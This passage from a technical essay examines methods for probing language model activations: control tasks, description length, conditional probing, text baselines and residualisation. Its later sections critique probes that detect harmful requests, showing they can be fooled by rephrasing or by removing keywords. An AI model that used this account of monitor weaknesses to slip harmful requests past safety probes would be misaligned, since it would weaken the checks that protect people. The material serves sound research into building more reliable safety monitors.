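Prompting is the worst of the three methods by selectivity but the best by the untrained-model baseline, because on the reset model it barely beats always guessing the most common tag (12.6%). This suggests that prompting learns little about the task on its own.

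Li and colleagues trace the contradiction to an assumption behind control tasks. Hewitt and Liang wrote that only the probe can learn a control task, since the labels are random. If so, a given probe's accuracy on random tags should be about the same on any model. But accuracy fell for all three methods when the model's weights were reset, from 74.5% to 7.7% for prompting.

The objection seems right, because control accuracy depends on both the probe and the representation. No model contains the random list of tags, but a probe can use that list only if it can tell which word an activation belongs to, and some models make this easier than others. Hewitt and Liang used this fact to explain the difference between ELMo's layers. Control accuracy is therefore most useful for comparing several probes on the same activations, as in their first experiment. When selectivity differs between two models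 or layers, it may be because one makes words easier to identify.

### Description length

To get clear differences in accuracy and selectivity, Zhang and Bowman had to cut the training data, and Hewitt and Liang had to shrink the probe. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) proposed a measure that accounts for the effort needed to reach a given accuracy.

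In one thought experiment, Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. If a probe gives the correct label a probability p, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits. That is almost 0 bits when the probe is confident and correct, 1 bit when p is 50%, and 3.3 bits when p is 10%.

Bob doesn't have a trained probe at the start, so Alice sends the labels in blocks. She sends the first block without any prediction. Both of them then train the same probe on the labels sent so far and use it to encode the next block. They retrain on everything sent up to that point and continue until Bob has all the labels. With n labels from K classes and blocks that end at t₁, t₂, …, t_S = n, the total length is

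L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(labels tᵢ + 1 to tᵢ₊₁ | their activations)

where i runs from 1 to S − 1 and pᵢ is the probe trained on the first tᵢ labels. Voita and Titov call this the online code. Sending everything without a probe costs n log₂ K bits.

This example uses 120 prompts with two possible labels, split into blocks that end at prompts 15, 30, 60 and 120. The probabilities below are invented, and each is the geometric mean of the probabilities the probe gives to the correct labels in that block.

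| Prompts | Easy labels: probability | Cost in bits | Hard labels: probability | Cost in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–15 | no probe yet | 15.0 | no probe yet | 15.0 |
| 16–30 | 0.80 | 4.8 | 0.50 | 15.0 |
| 31–60 | 0.90 | 4.6 | 0.60 | 22.1 |
| 61–120 | 0.95 | 4.4 | 0.95 | 4.4 |
| **Total** | | **28.8** | | **56.5** |

In the last block, the probe does equally well on both sets of labels, so comparing final scores would show no difference. But the hard labels take almost twice as many bits to encode, because the probe needed more examples to learn them. Without a probe, either set would take 120 bits.

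Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's tagging experiment using a probe with two hidden layers. On ELMo's input vectors, accuracy was higher for the random tags (96.3%) than for the real ones (93.7%), so selectivity was negative. But description length, measured with the online code, was shorter for the real tags (173 kilobits) than for the random ones (302 kilobits). The gap was larger on the first contextual layer, with 96 kilobits for the real tags and 515 for the random ones. Voita and Titov also varied the probe's size and depth. On the input vectors, accuracy was higher for the random tags in 8 of 10 settings, while description length was shorter for the real tags in all 10.

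A second version of the measure, the variational code, counts the bits needed to describe the probe's weights as well as the labels. Training then removes units that the probe doesn't need. On the first contextual layer, the probe's two hidden layers kept 55 and 35 units for the real tags, but 272 and 260 for the random ones. The two codes gave similar lengths, and Voita and Titov conclude that needing few examples and only a small probe both reflect a strong regularity in the data.

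Description length also separated trained from untrained models more clearly than accuracy did. On a larger dataset of part-of-speech tags, probe accuracy was 97.8% for trained ELMo and 95.7% for a version with random weights above the input vectors. The online code lengths were 192 kilobits for the trained model and 294 kilobits for the random one.

A short code shows that the labels are easy to learn from the activations, but not which property makes them easy to learn. When the final punctuation mark predicts the label, as in the earlier example, a probe on the last token needs only a few examples and the code will be very short. A subtler distinction, such as that between a worried question and a malicious one, would probably take more examples and produce a longer code. Description length can therefore be lower for a probe that relies on a confound than for one that detects intent.

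### Why a selective probe can still read the wrong property

A probe can memorise the labels of particular items, such as words or templates, or it can be confounded, meaning it has learned a general rule about the wrong property. Testing on held-out items reveals memorisation, but a confounded probe still does well on them if they come from the same source as the training data. Using more data or a smaller probe makes memorisation harder but helps little against a confound, because small probes learn simple rules about format well.

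The probe in the earlier two-coordinate example relied mostly on the form of the sentence. It gets 100% accuracy on new prompts from the same source and would get about 50% on shuffled labels, so its selectivity is 50 points, the highest expected value for two equally common classes. Yet it misclassifies every prompt when the link between form and intent is reversed. A probe with weights (1, 0), which uses only the intent coordinate, has the same selectivity.

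Selectivity can't distinguish a probe that detects intent from one that detects surface form, because shuffling the labels removes their correlation with both properties. Accuracy therefore drops by the same amount for both probes. Assigning a random label to each template has the same effect, because those labels are also unrelated to either property.

In their survey, Barez and colleagues write that high selectivity indicates that a representation "genuinely encodes the target property", and they recommend control tasks for distinguishing genuine decodability from the use of spurious features. But they also warn that a probe may detect something merely correlated with the property, such as word frequency, which is correlated with part of speech. Their example shows a problem with the claim about selectivity, because a probe that detected only whether a word is common or rare would have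 positive selectivity without detecting grammar. It would do better than chance on real tags, since articles and prepositions are common and most rare words are nouns. Frequency would help it little on the control task, where the tags were drawn without regard to frequency.

The claim also fits badly with Hewitt and Liang's own results. On one layer of ELMo, selectivity was 26.0 with a linear probe and 4.5 with a neural network probe. Both probes used the same activations, so the difference can't come from whether those activations encode parts of speech. High selectivity supports the narrower claim that the probe learns the real labels much more easily than arbitrary ones, so memorisation is a poor explanation for its score. The activations contain something that correlates with the label, which could be the named property or a confound.

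Belinkov describes a variant by Pimentel and colleagues that uses mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. They compare how much information the activations contain about the label before and after applying a "control function" to them. Belinkov reports that later work found this method almost equivalent to control tasks, both in theory and in experiments. The method can't by itself distinguish intent from surface features either, because information about format counts as information about the label whenever the two are correlated.

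### Controls that keep the confound

A researcher who suspects a particular confound can build a control that leaves it in place. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, did this in a study of models that write out their reasoning before answering. They saved the activations from each token of the reasoning. Then they gave the model the same question with an instruction to answer at once, and replaced the activation at the end of the prompt with a saved one. Mehrafarin and Konstas trained linear probes to predict, from the saved activation alone, whether the replacement would lead to the correct answer. They used 25 reasoning tasks and two open models, LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B.

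The obvious confound was position. Activations from early in the reasoning lead to the correct answer more often than later ones, so a probe could score above chance by working out where a token came from. Mehrafarin and Konstas trained two kinds of control probe:

- **The origin control** gives every activation at the same position one random label. This is Hewitt and Liang's method with positions in place of words, and it measures how well a probe can identify a position and memorise its label.
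- **The within-position control** shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position. Each position keeps its true success rate, but which question succeeds there becomes random. A probe can then do well only by predicting the success rate of each position.

They defined selectivity as the real probe's AUROC minus the control probe's. Averaged over the 25 tasks, the values were:

| | LLaMA 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
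|---|---|---|
| AUROC of the real probe | 0.836 | 0.796 |
| AUROC on the origin control | 0.615 | 0.599 |
| Selectivity (origin) | 0.221 | 0.197 |
| AUROC on the within-position control | 0.552 | 0.532 |
| Selectivity (within position) | 0.284 | 0.263 |

The within-position figures are more useful here because that control keeps only the link between position and success. Position alone gave an AUROC of about 0.55, so it can't explain most of a score of 0.84. Selectivity against this control was positive for all 50 probes. It was lowest, at 0.042, for Qwen on causal judgement questions, where the real probe was close to chance (0.524).

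Selectivity against the within-position control was still positive on average, but smaller, at 0.145 for LLaMA and 0.123 for Qwen. This control accounts only for position. For example, activations might lead to the correct answer more often when they come from tokens where the reasoning states that answer. A probe could then detect that an answer is being stated, and neither control would rule this out. Mehrafarin and Konstas did keep all activations from the same question together in either the training or the test data, and they also tested probes on tasks not used to train them.

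The same idea could work for intent. Suppose that 90% of harmful prompts and 10% of harmless ones are commands, the rest are questions, and the two classes are equally common. A researcher shuffles the labels among the commands and, separately, among the questions. Commands still have a 90% chance of being labelled harmful, but the label no longer depends on what a particular command asks for. A control probe that uses only the format gets an AUROC of 0.90 on these labels. If the real probe scores 0.93, its selectivity is 0.43 against ordinary shuffling but only 0.03 against shuffling within formats, so it may have learned little besides format.

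Even a perfect intent probe could reach a selectivity of only 0.10 in this example, because the control scores 0.90. Low selectivity is therefore hard to interpret without separate AUROCs for commands and questions. Within each group, a probe that reads only format would score 0.5 and a perfect intent probe would score 1.

If every harmful prompt is a command and every harmless one a question, shuffling labels within each format produces control labels identical to the real ones. Selectivity is then zero, as it should be, because such data can't distinguish a probe of intent from a probe of format. The researcher also has to think of a confound before building a control for it. A text-only baseline, which tries to predict the label from the words of the prompt without the model's activations, doesn't require the researcher to identify confounds in advance.

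## How much of a probe's success could come from the text alone?

All the information a probe uses could come from the text, because a language model computes its activations from the prompt. A text-only baseline can show whether the activations make that information easier to use than simple features of the text do.

### Activations add no information

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, made this argument formally. They treat probing as an estimate of the mutual information between the activation and the label:

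I(label; activation) = H(label) − H(label | activation)

H is entropy, or average uncertainty in bits. If half of all prompts are harmful, H(label) is 1 bit, and an activation that always revealed the label would have a mutual information of 1 bit with it. A standard theorem called the data-processing inequality says that a calculation can lose information about the label but never add any:

I(label; activation) ≤ I(label; text)

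A model's activations contain as much information as the text if different texts always produce different activations, since the text could then in principle be worked out from the activations. Pimentel and colleagues argue that this holds for BERT, an early Google language model. By their definition, looking for grammar in BERT's activations is "nonsensical", because we already know that the activations contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does.

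Their argument also contradicts the usual advice to keep probes simple. Any real probe gives a lower bound on the mutual information, and a more accurate probe gives a tighter one, so researchers should use the best probe they can train, however complex. A perfect probe for intent would then measure how clearly the prompts reveal intent, which is a property of the prompts rather than the model.

Pimentel and colleagues compared BERT with fastText, which gives each word the same vector in every sentence. In English, uncertainty about a word's part of speech fell from 3.61 bits to 0.39 with fastText and to 0.23 with BERT. But BERT did better in only five of the eleven languages tested. In Basque, BERT left 0.36 bits of uncertainty and fastText left 0.29, which should be impossible if a word's identity can be recovered from its BERT activation. They attribute this to the difficulty of learning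 the task from limited data. They conclude that research should focus on how easily a probe can extract information, but leave open how to define that ease.

### Usable information and conditional probing

An encrypted document and its readable version have the same mutual information with the document's topic, but only the readable one helps someone without the key. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, use this example to argue that probing shouldn't aim to estimate mutual information at all. They measure usable information instead, building on earlier work by Xu and colleagues. The researcher first chooses a family V of classifiers, such as all linear ones. The uncertainty that remains after seeing a representation R is the lowest average loss that any classifier f in the family can achieve:

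H_V(label | R) = min over f in V of the average of −log₂ f(correct label | R)

Usable information is H_V(label) − H_V(label | R), where H_V(label) is the loss without access to R. Unlike mutual information, it can grow when a model processes its input, just as decrypting a document makes it more useful to a reader.

A common way to compare a representation with a baseline is to train a probe on each and subtract the scores. This can mislead when the two are good at different things. Suppose that vocabulary reveals the intent of 60% of prompts and says nothing about the rest, while the activations reveal intent only for that remaining 40%. Where a classifier has no information, it guesses and is right half the time:

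| Prompts | Words only | Activations only | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary reveals intent (60%) | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| Vocabulary reveals nothing (40%) | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| **All prompts** | **80%** | **70%** | **100%** |

Simple subtraction gives 70 − 80 = −10 points, as if the activations were worse than useless. Conditional probing subtracts the baseline's score from the score of a probe that gets the baseline and the activations together:

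performance(baseline + activations) − performance(baseline)

This gives 100 − 80 = 20 points, which is what the activations add to the words.

Hewitt and colleagues used conditional probing to compare ELMo's two contextual layers again, after Hewitt and Liang had suspected that easily identified words gave the first layer an advantage. By simple subtraction, the first layer had 0.20 bits of usable information about parts of speech beyond the input vectors, and the second had 0.16. Conditional probing raised these to 0.22 and 0.20, halving the gap. In RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, information about parts of speech seemed to fade in the later layers, but conditional probing showed that the information not available from the input vectors lasted much deeper into the network. Conditioning made no difference for sentiment or for names of people and places.

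For a probe of harmful intent, the baseline could be a linear classifier trained on the prompt's words, length and format. If the probe beats it, the activations give a linear classifier information it can't get from those features. That information could be about intent, or about a confound the baseline omits, such as the prompt's topic.

### What different baselines rule out

A text-only baseline is useful because of what it can't do. A large language model trained directly on the text might match any probe, but it could do so by working out the intent, so a tie with it would not suggest that the probe relies on surface features. Belinkov lists such dedicated models among the upper bounds for probing, along with human performance. Baselines meant to expose surface features have to be much weaker:

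| Baseline | What it can use | What could still explain a probe that beats it |
|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | Which words occur | Phrases, punctuation, similar words |
| N-grams | Short sequences of words or characters | Similar words, topic, patterns across the whole sentence |
| Sentence embedding | A vector for the whole text from a separate neural network | Style or topic that the probed model makes easier to use |

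A bag-of-words classifier gives "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" the same score. An n-gram classifier can distinguish the two and can also use spelling and punctuation, but what it learns about "poison" doesn't carry over to "toxin". Sentence embeddings usually place words with similar meanings close together, because the network that produces them was trained on a large amount of text.

A probe has the same advantage over both word-based baselines, so Reblitz-Richardson's comparison with a words-only classifier couldn't rule out that the probe responds to unpleasant words in general. Comparing a probe with a word-based baseline at several training set sizes would show whether the baseline matches the probe when given more data.

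If a bag-of-words classifier scores as well as the probe, then vocabulary is enough to solve the dataset, and a high score on it is no evidence that the probe detects intent. The probe might still detect intent, because two classifiers can reach the same score in different ways. A tie with a classifier that uses sentence embeddings is harder to interpret, since the embeddings might represent intent too. Studies of harmful prompts make the bag-of-words comparison with Naive Bayes, which treats each word as separate evidence, while some studies of deception filter out text that reveals the label.

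Queries whose meaning and surface cues point to different answers are more informative, and one recent study tested both probes and text baselines on them.

### Predicting what a query requires

Choo, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structured but Silent*, asked whether a model's activations reveal what an AI assistant would need to do to answer a query. They gave each query three labels:

- **Source**: whether the information is already available, in the query or in the model's general knowledge, or has to come from outside. "Which chemical element has the symbol Fe?" needs nothing from outside, but "What is Cristiano Ronaldo's current club?" does.
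- **Transformation**: whether the answer only has to be looked up or requires further work, such as arithmetic or a comparison.
- **World effect**: whether the query only asks for information or also asks for a change, such as setting an alarm.

Each label had its own logistic regression probe, trained on 1,600 queries using the activation at the last token of the prompt. Half of the queries came mainly from existing benchmarks, and in this half a combination of labels often went with one source. For example, self-contained arithmetic came from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Language models wrote the other half in groups of eight. Each group covered every combination of labels within the same scenario, so that topic would be a poor guide to the label.

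The main test set had 920 queries, including 400 from subject areas left out of the newly written training data and 200 mostly from other benchmarks. A separate set of 220 queries contained misleading cues. In one, a report called "Current Stock" is said to list 44 USB-C cables, and the question is how many cables the report lists. The words "Current Stock" suggest a live inventory, but the answer is in the query. GPT-5 wrote these queries, and Claude Sonnet 5 checked them by labelling them without seeing the intended answers. Choo and colleagues finalized the set before testing and didn't select queries that the baselines got wrong, so the comparison wasn't biased against the baselines.

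The results for Llama 3.1 8B, in percent, were:

| | Probe | Bag of words | N-grams | Sentence embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main test, all three labels correct | 94.0 | 83.3 | 86.0 | 84.1 |
| Misleading cues, all three labels correct | 60.5 | 38.6 | 35.9 | 37.3 |
| Misleading cue about source | 72.7 | 61.0 | 64.9 | 55.8 |
| Misleading cue about transformation | 67.1 | 44.3 | 44.3 | 55.7 |
| Misleading cue about world effect | 97.3 | 79.5 | 76.7 | 75.3 |

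The last three rows give accuracy on the label the cue targets. Guessing would get one label right about half the time and all three right 12.5% of the time.

The baselines scored 83% to 86% on the main test, so most queries can be labelled from fairly simple features of the text. The probe made fewer than half as many errors as the best baseline, and its lead grew to more than 20 points on the misleading queries, so the activations clearly make something available that the baselines lack. Probes on three other models gave similar results, scoring 92.5% to 94.8% on the main test and 58.2% to 62.3% on the misleading queries.

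The probe also lost a third of its accuracy when surface cues favoured the wrong label. It can outperform the baselines and still make these errors if its score combines evidence about what the query requires with evidence from surface cues. Suppose the requirement adds between 0 and 4 points for the correct label, spread evenly across queries, and a surface cue adds 1 point. On ordinary queries both favour the correct label, so the probe is always right. On a misleading query the cue subtracts 1 point, so the probe is right only when the requirement adds more than 1, which happens 75% of the time. A weaker classifier, for which the requirement adds between 0 and 2 points, would also be perfect on ordinary queries but right on only half of the misleading ones. Training does little to stop either classifier from using the cue, because the cue usually helps on the training data.

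The cues may not account for the whole drop. The probe got the targeted label right on 174 of the 220 misleading queries, but on 41 of those it got another label wrong. Errors on individual labels were much rarer in the main test, at 1% to 3%. The misleading wording may have affected the other labels too, or these queries may be unlike the training data. Testing the probe on a neutral version of each query, with a report titled "Cable Count" for example, would help separate the two explanations.

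The probe held up best on world effect, where the label depends partly on wording. Choo and colleagues assigned the label from the query's explicit verbs and deliberately ignored further aims, so "find a hotel" counts as a request for information even if the user means to book one. This makes the labelling consistent, but it means the 97.3% is evidence about the literal request, not the intent behind it.

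Choo and colleagues also gave Llama the definitions and four labelled examples and asked it to classify the main test queries itself. It got all three labels right only 68.0% of the time. They describe this as a gap between the information in the activations and what the model expresses, which is the finding the study's title refers to. But the bag-of-words classifier, which has no hidden knowledge to express, also beat the model's own answers, at 83.3%. Like the probe, it had learned the labelling rules from 1,600 examples, while the model had only four. At least part of the gap may therefore come from the extra training. Choo and colleagues acknowledge that other prompts or training might let the models express the same labels.

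### Regressing out format

Another approach, called residualisation, is to remove the suspected confounds from the activations and see whether a probe can still work. The researcher fits a regression that predicts each activation from the confounds, subtracts the prediction, and trains a new probe on what is left, the residual.

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, applied it to claims that language models have separate internal representations for different kinds of reasoning. They gave Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters, 250 questions from each of three benchmarks:

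- **LogiQA 2.0** for deduction, or working out what must follow from given statements. Each question has four options.
- **ARC-Challenge** for induction, or generalising from observed patterns. These are science questions, also with four options.
- **αNLI** for abduction, or choosing the best explanation of what was observed. These questions have two options.

Sahoo and colleagues trained a linear probe on the last token of the prompt at layer 32 of 40, and it identified the kind of reasoning with 100% accuracy. Because every question's reasoning label came from its dataset, the probe could equally well have been identifying the dataset. A probe they trained to identify the dataset also scored 100%, as it had to, because the two tasks divide the questions identically and differ only in the names of the classes.

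Accuracy also stayed near perfect when they tested only LogiQA and ARC, which both have four options, so the number of options can't be the only cue. They report that a classifier using only the number of options scored 33.3%, which is hard to explain. Only αNLI questions have two options, so a fitted classifier should get all of those right and half of the rest, for about 67%.

Sahoo and colleagues regressed the activations on the source dataset, the number of options and the length of the model's response. Probe accuracy fell from 100% on the original activations to about 33.5% on the residuals, almost exactly chance for three classes. They concluded that the separation between kinds of reasoning is "entirely" driven by format.

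### Why the fall to chance was guaranteed

The regression was free to predict a different activation for each dataset. The best prediction based on the dataset alone is that dataset's average activation, so the residuals in every dataset average zero. Here is how that works for one number in the activation, with invented values for six questions:

| Dataset | Reasoning label | Activation | Dataset average | Residual |
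|---|---|---|---|---|
| LogiQA | deductive | 5.2 | 5 | 0.2 |
| LogiQA | deductive | 4.8 | 5 | −0.2 |
| ARC | inductive | 3.1 | 3 | 0.1 |
| ARC | inductive | 2.9 | 3 | −0.1 |
| αNLI | abductive | 1.3 | 1 | 0.3 |
| αNLI | abductive | 0.7 | 1 | −0.3 |

Suppose this number depends only on the kind of reasoning, with 5 for deduction, 3 for induction and 1 for abduction, plus a little noise. Subtracting each dataset's average removes the whole difference between the kinds of reasoning and leaves only the noise. The residuals would be the same if the number depended only on the benchmark's style. Because each dataset supplied one reasoning label, regressing out the dataset also regresses out the label the probe is supposed to predict.

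*LEACE* (2023) proves that a linear probe can achieve a lower expected loss than a constant guess if and only if the classes differ in average activation. The proof applies to any convex loss, including the cross-entropy used in logistic regression. If every class has the same average activation, a linear probe also gives every class the same average scores. With a convex loss, the probe's average loss on each class is at least as high as the loss at those average scores, so a constant guess with those scores does at least as well. The best probe then ignores the activation and, with three equally common classes, is right a third of the time.

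Sahoo and colleagues used ridge regression, which shrinks the fitted effects slightly, so it doesn't completely remove the dataset averages. With 250 questions per dataset, a penalty of 1 and the dataset as the only feature, about 0.4% of the original difference between datasets would remain. That is consistent with their result, which was almost exactly at chance.

Researchers use the same kind of operation to delete a concept they know is present. *LEACE* equalised the average BERT activations of short biographies of men and women. Logistic regression then predicted gender no better than chance, while its accuracy at predicting profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. The chance-level result doesn't show whether the original activations represented gender, which they clearly did.

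*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a linear score can have the same average in both classes and still have an AUROC above 0.5. If one class has scores of 0, 0 and 0 and the other has 1, 1 and −2, both average zero, but the second class scores higher in six of the nine pairs, for an AUROC of 0.67. Logistic regression would not find this pattern, because any nonzero weight on the score would increase its training loss.

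Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that including the dataset in the regression may remove real signal along with format. They suggest regressing out only the number of options and the response length. If accuracy stayed high, that would show that those two features don't explain the separation, but differences in topic and vocabulary still might. Controlling for response length could also remove real signal, since different kinds of reasoning might lead to answers of different lengths.

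### The behavioural and steering tests

As further evidence that the model uses one strategy for all three kinds of question, Sahoo and colleagues matched each piece of written reasoning to the most similar description of deduction, induction or abduction. The result agreed with the dataset's label 42.5% of the time, against 33.3% by chance, which they call marginal. But if the comparison used all 750 answers, the standard error would be only about 1.7 points, so an excess of 9 points is unlikely to be luck. The written reasoning may differ between datasets, or some of the wording may just reflect the topic. Either way, the result is weak support for a uniform strategy.

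The other test was steering, which means adding a direction to the activations while the model generates its answer. Sahoo and colleagues took the difference-of-means direction between two kinds of reasoning and added it at layer 32, using at most 15 questions that the model had previously answered wrongly. The model then answered 40.0% of them correctly. With random directions of the same strength, the average was 31.7%. They estimated the p-value from 20 random directions, and the reported value matches a case in which five did at least as well as the real one:

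p = (5 + 1) / (20 + 1) = 0.286

Without the random directions as a control, the 40% might have looked like a success. On four-option questions, a model that picked at random among the three options it hadn't chosen would correct a third of its errors, so a result near 32% may mean only that the disturbance made the model guess again. But with so few questions, the 8.3-point gap between the real and random directions amounts to about one answer, and the test could easily have missed a moderate effect. The test also measured whether steering corrected mistakes, and the direction could change the kind of reasoning without correcting them.

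The experiment therefore supports a weaker claim than the one in the paper's title. The probe's perfect score is no evidence that Qwen3-14B represents kinds of reasoning, because knowing which dataset an example comes from predicts the label just as well. The data also can't show that format alone explains the score, since format and reasoning never vary separately. Conditional probing wouldn't separate them either, because a baseline that includes the dataset already predicts every label and leaves nothing for the activations to add.

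### When residualisation can work

Residualisation can distinguish intent from format if the two sometimes disagree. Take the earlier example in which 90% of harmful prompts and 10% of harmless ones are commands and the rest are questions. Suppose one number in the activation represents only intent, with +1 for harmful and −1 for harmless. It averages 0.8 for commands and −0.8 for questions, and regression on format subtracts these averages:

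| Prompt | Share of prompts | Intent | Predicted from format | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful command | 45% | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Harmful question | 5% | 1 | −0.8 | 1.8 |
| Harmless command | 5% | −1 | 0.8 | −1.8 |
| Harmless question | 45% | −1 | −0.8 | −0.2 |

Every harmful prompt still has a positive residual and every harmless prompt has a negative one, so a probe can separate them perfectly. If a number represented only format, its residual would be zero for every prompt and the probe would perform at chance.

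The procedure still removes much of the real signal. The difference between the class averages shrinks from 2 to 0.72, even though the number contained only intent. The share that remains is 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the confound and the label. Here ρ is 0.8, so 36% remains; at a correlation of 1, as in the reasoning study, nothing does. In noisy activations, a lower score after residualisation may therefore be due to this loss rather than to the probe having relied on format. Reporting ρ, or the number of prompts in each combination of label and confound, would help readers judge how much signal could have survived.

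Residualisation can also leak information about the confounds into the data. *Pitfalls in using ML to predict cognitive function performance* found that predictions of cognitive test scores became slightly more accurate after age, sex and education were removed, although removing useful information should have made them worse. It concludes that the removal itself caused the leak. Hamdan, Love and colleagues (2023) named this problem in the title of *Confound-leakage*. The risk is greatest when confounds correlate strongly with the target and there are many features, as there are in a language model's activations. A nonlinear classifier may be able to detect traces of the amount subtracted from each group. A linear probe is less exposed to this, but regression removes only the confounds the researcher lists. If the harmful prompts also came from a different website than the harmless ones,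 a probe trained on the residuals could still use the style of that site.

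## Do probes for harmful requests detect harmful intent?

Researchers usually train a probe for harmful requests on harmful prompts from one dataset and ordinary prompts from another. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested what such probes learn, using seven open models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families, with 4 to 72 billion parameters. They trained their probes on the last token's activations at the last layer. The probes were support vector machines, which separate two classes with the boundary that leaves the widest gap between them. Logistic regression and a small neural network gave similar results on the one model where they were tried.

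When the test prompts came from the same two datasets as the training prompts, accuracy was above 98% in every combination. Wang and colleagues then trained probes on Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions, together with one of two harmful datasets, and tested them on three datasets the probes had never seen. HarmBench and AdvBench contain only harmful prompts, and Dolly contains only harmless ones. The results for Llama 3.1 70B, in percent, were:

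| Harmful training data | Accuracy, same sources | HarmBench prompts flagged | AdvBench prompts flagged | Dolly prompts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTailsEval | 99.6 | 13.0 | 16.7 | 14.4 |
| ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 5.4 |

Wang and colleagues report all these results as accuracy, but accuracy measures different things on different datasets. On HarmBench, where every prompt is harmful, it is the detection rate at the probe's default threshold. On Dolly, it is the share of prompts the probe does not flag, so the last column above is 100 minus their figure. The drop from 99.4% to 0.5% therefore compares accuracy on a mix of harmful and harmless prompts with the detection rate on harmful prompts alone.

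The paper reports no AUROC, so we can't tell directly whether the probes ranked the new prompts badly or only scored them all too low. But a misplaced threshold can't be the whole explanation, because in 9 of the 14 combinations of model and training data, the probe flagged a smaller share of HarmBench's harmful prompts than of Dolly's harmless ones. If every harmful prompt had scored above every harmless one, no threshold could have produced that result.

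We don't know how bad the ranking was. In the bottom row of the table, 5.4% of the harmless Dolly prompts and 0.5% of the harmful HarmBench prompts are above the threshold, but the order of the rest is unknown. The AUROC could be anywhere from about 0.005, if the remaining harmful prompts all scored below the remaining harmless ones, to about 0.95, if they all scored above them.

Wang and colleagues also trained Naive Bayes classifiers on short word sequences. On test data from the same sources as the training data, these classifiers scored between 84% and 100%, mostly above 95%. Short word sequences are therefore nearly enough to classify these datasets, though the similar scores don't prove that the probes relied on them. Probes on the first layer, where a model has barely begun to combine the words of a prompt, also scored 94% to 98%.

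### Harmless requests in a harmful form

To find out what the probes were using, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite the harmful prompts so that they kept their grammar and length but became harmless. "How to make a bomb", for example, became "How to make a bread". They then had GPT-4o paraphrase these cleaned prompts, so that the content stayed harmless and the phrasing changed too. For probes trained on HarmBench and Alpaca, the results in percent were:

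| Model | Accuracy on original data | Cleaned prompts called harmless | Paraphrased cleaned prompts called harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 98.6 | 24.5 | 90.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.3 | 21.0 | 98.0 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 99.5 | 36.5 | 100.0 |

The column headings involve a choice, because the paper is inconsistent about what accuracy means for cleaned prompts. Wang and colleagues write that a classifier that understood harm should do much worse on these prompts, as if accuracy were the share flagged as harmful. But their discussion of the paraphrases treats accuracy as the share correctly called harmless. The second reading makes more sense, because under the first, Llama's probe would have flagged 21% of the harmless prompts before paraphrasing and 98% afterwards.

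Llama's probe flagged 79% of the cleaned HarmBench prompts even though GPT-4o had replaced the dangerous words, so something about the form of the requests was enough to trigger it. Wang and colleagues call these cues "instructional patterns". The cleaned prompts may also have been odd in other ways, because GPT-4o was instructed to pick similar-looking words. One example in its instructions turned "launder money" into "lauder clothes".

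The experiment includes harmful requests in their original form, harmless requests in that form, and harmless requests in a new form. It doesn't include harmful requests that GPT-4o had paraphrased in the same way. A probe that used only form would classify those as harmless too, while one that also used content would still flag many of them. The published results can't distinguish between these two kinds of probe.

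Finally, Wang and colleagues tested the effect of vocabulary by running their probes on the safe prompts in XSTest, such as the question about killing a Python process. The probes flagged between 40% and 80% of them, which is strong evidence that alarming words raise the score. Wang and colleagues didn't run the probes on the unsafe counterparts, such as the question about killing a person, so we don't know whether those would have scored higher.

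### Did the models know?

Wang and colleagues also asked three of the models directly whether each prompt was harmful. The models labelled 96.5% to 99.8% of the AdvBench and HarmBench prompts harmful, and at least 99.8% of the Alpaca and Dolly prompts not harmful. Llama 3.1 8B labelled 99.5% of the HarmBench prompts harmful, while the probes on its activations had flagged 29.0% or 7.5%, depending on the probes' training data. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models understand harmfulness and that the probes fail to use this understanding.

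So their results count against the probes, and they agree that the models can detect more than the probes do. But the comparison somewhat favors the models. Asking a model to classify a prompt may cause it to compute something it otherwise wouldn't. These four datasets are also the ones that word counts can nearly solve, so a model could do well by relying on alarming words. Asking the models about the cleaned prompts and the XSTest prompts would have been a harder test.

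They also found that harmful prompts and their cleaned versions fall into the same clusters in plots of the activations. They take this as a sign that structure shapes the activations more than meaning does, which seems to support the opposite conclusion. But such plots show only the directions in which activations vary most. In the earlier two-coordinate example, a plot of the main direction would have shown mostly form, even though the activations also encoded intent.

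### A ranking that reversed

*The Illusion of Intent*, an abstract listed by the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, reports an even larger failure. Probes for malicious intent had an AUROC of 1.0, which fell below 0.10 when words that strongly predicted the label were removed. The abstract, whose subtitle calls the probes "sophisticated keyword counters", reports this effect in several language models.

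If the words had been the probes' only source of information, the AUROC would have been about 0.5. A value below 0.10 means that the ranking reversed, so the scores still carried information about the label. Deleting the word "bomb" from a request may also delete the harmful intent, but that would not explain the reversal, because even a perfect detector of intent would then have an AUROC of 0.5.

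The cause of the reversal isn't clear from the abstract. One possibility is prompt length, since the harmful prompts could end up at the bottom of the ranking if the deletions shortened them most and the probe gave shorter prompts lower scores. Whatever the cause, the result is good evidence that these probes depended on vocabulary.

The proposed remedy is Contrastive Intent Probing, which trains the probe on pairs of malicious and benign prompts that share vocabulary. According to the abstract, this substantially improved results on new pairs with shared vocabulary. The evidence is described there as a "preliminary pilot study", and the abstract gives no figures for the improvement.

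### Training on prompts that share their alarming words

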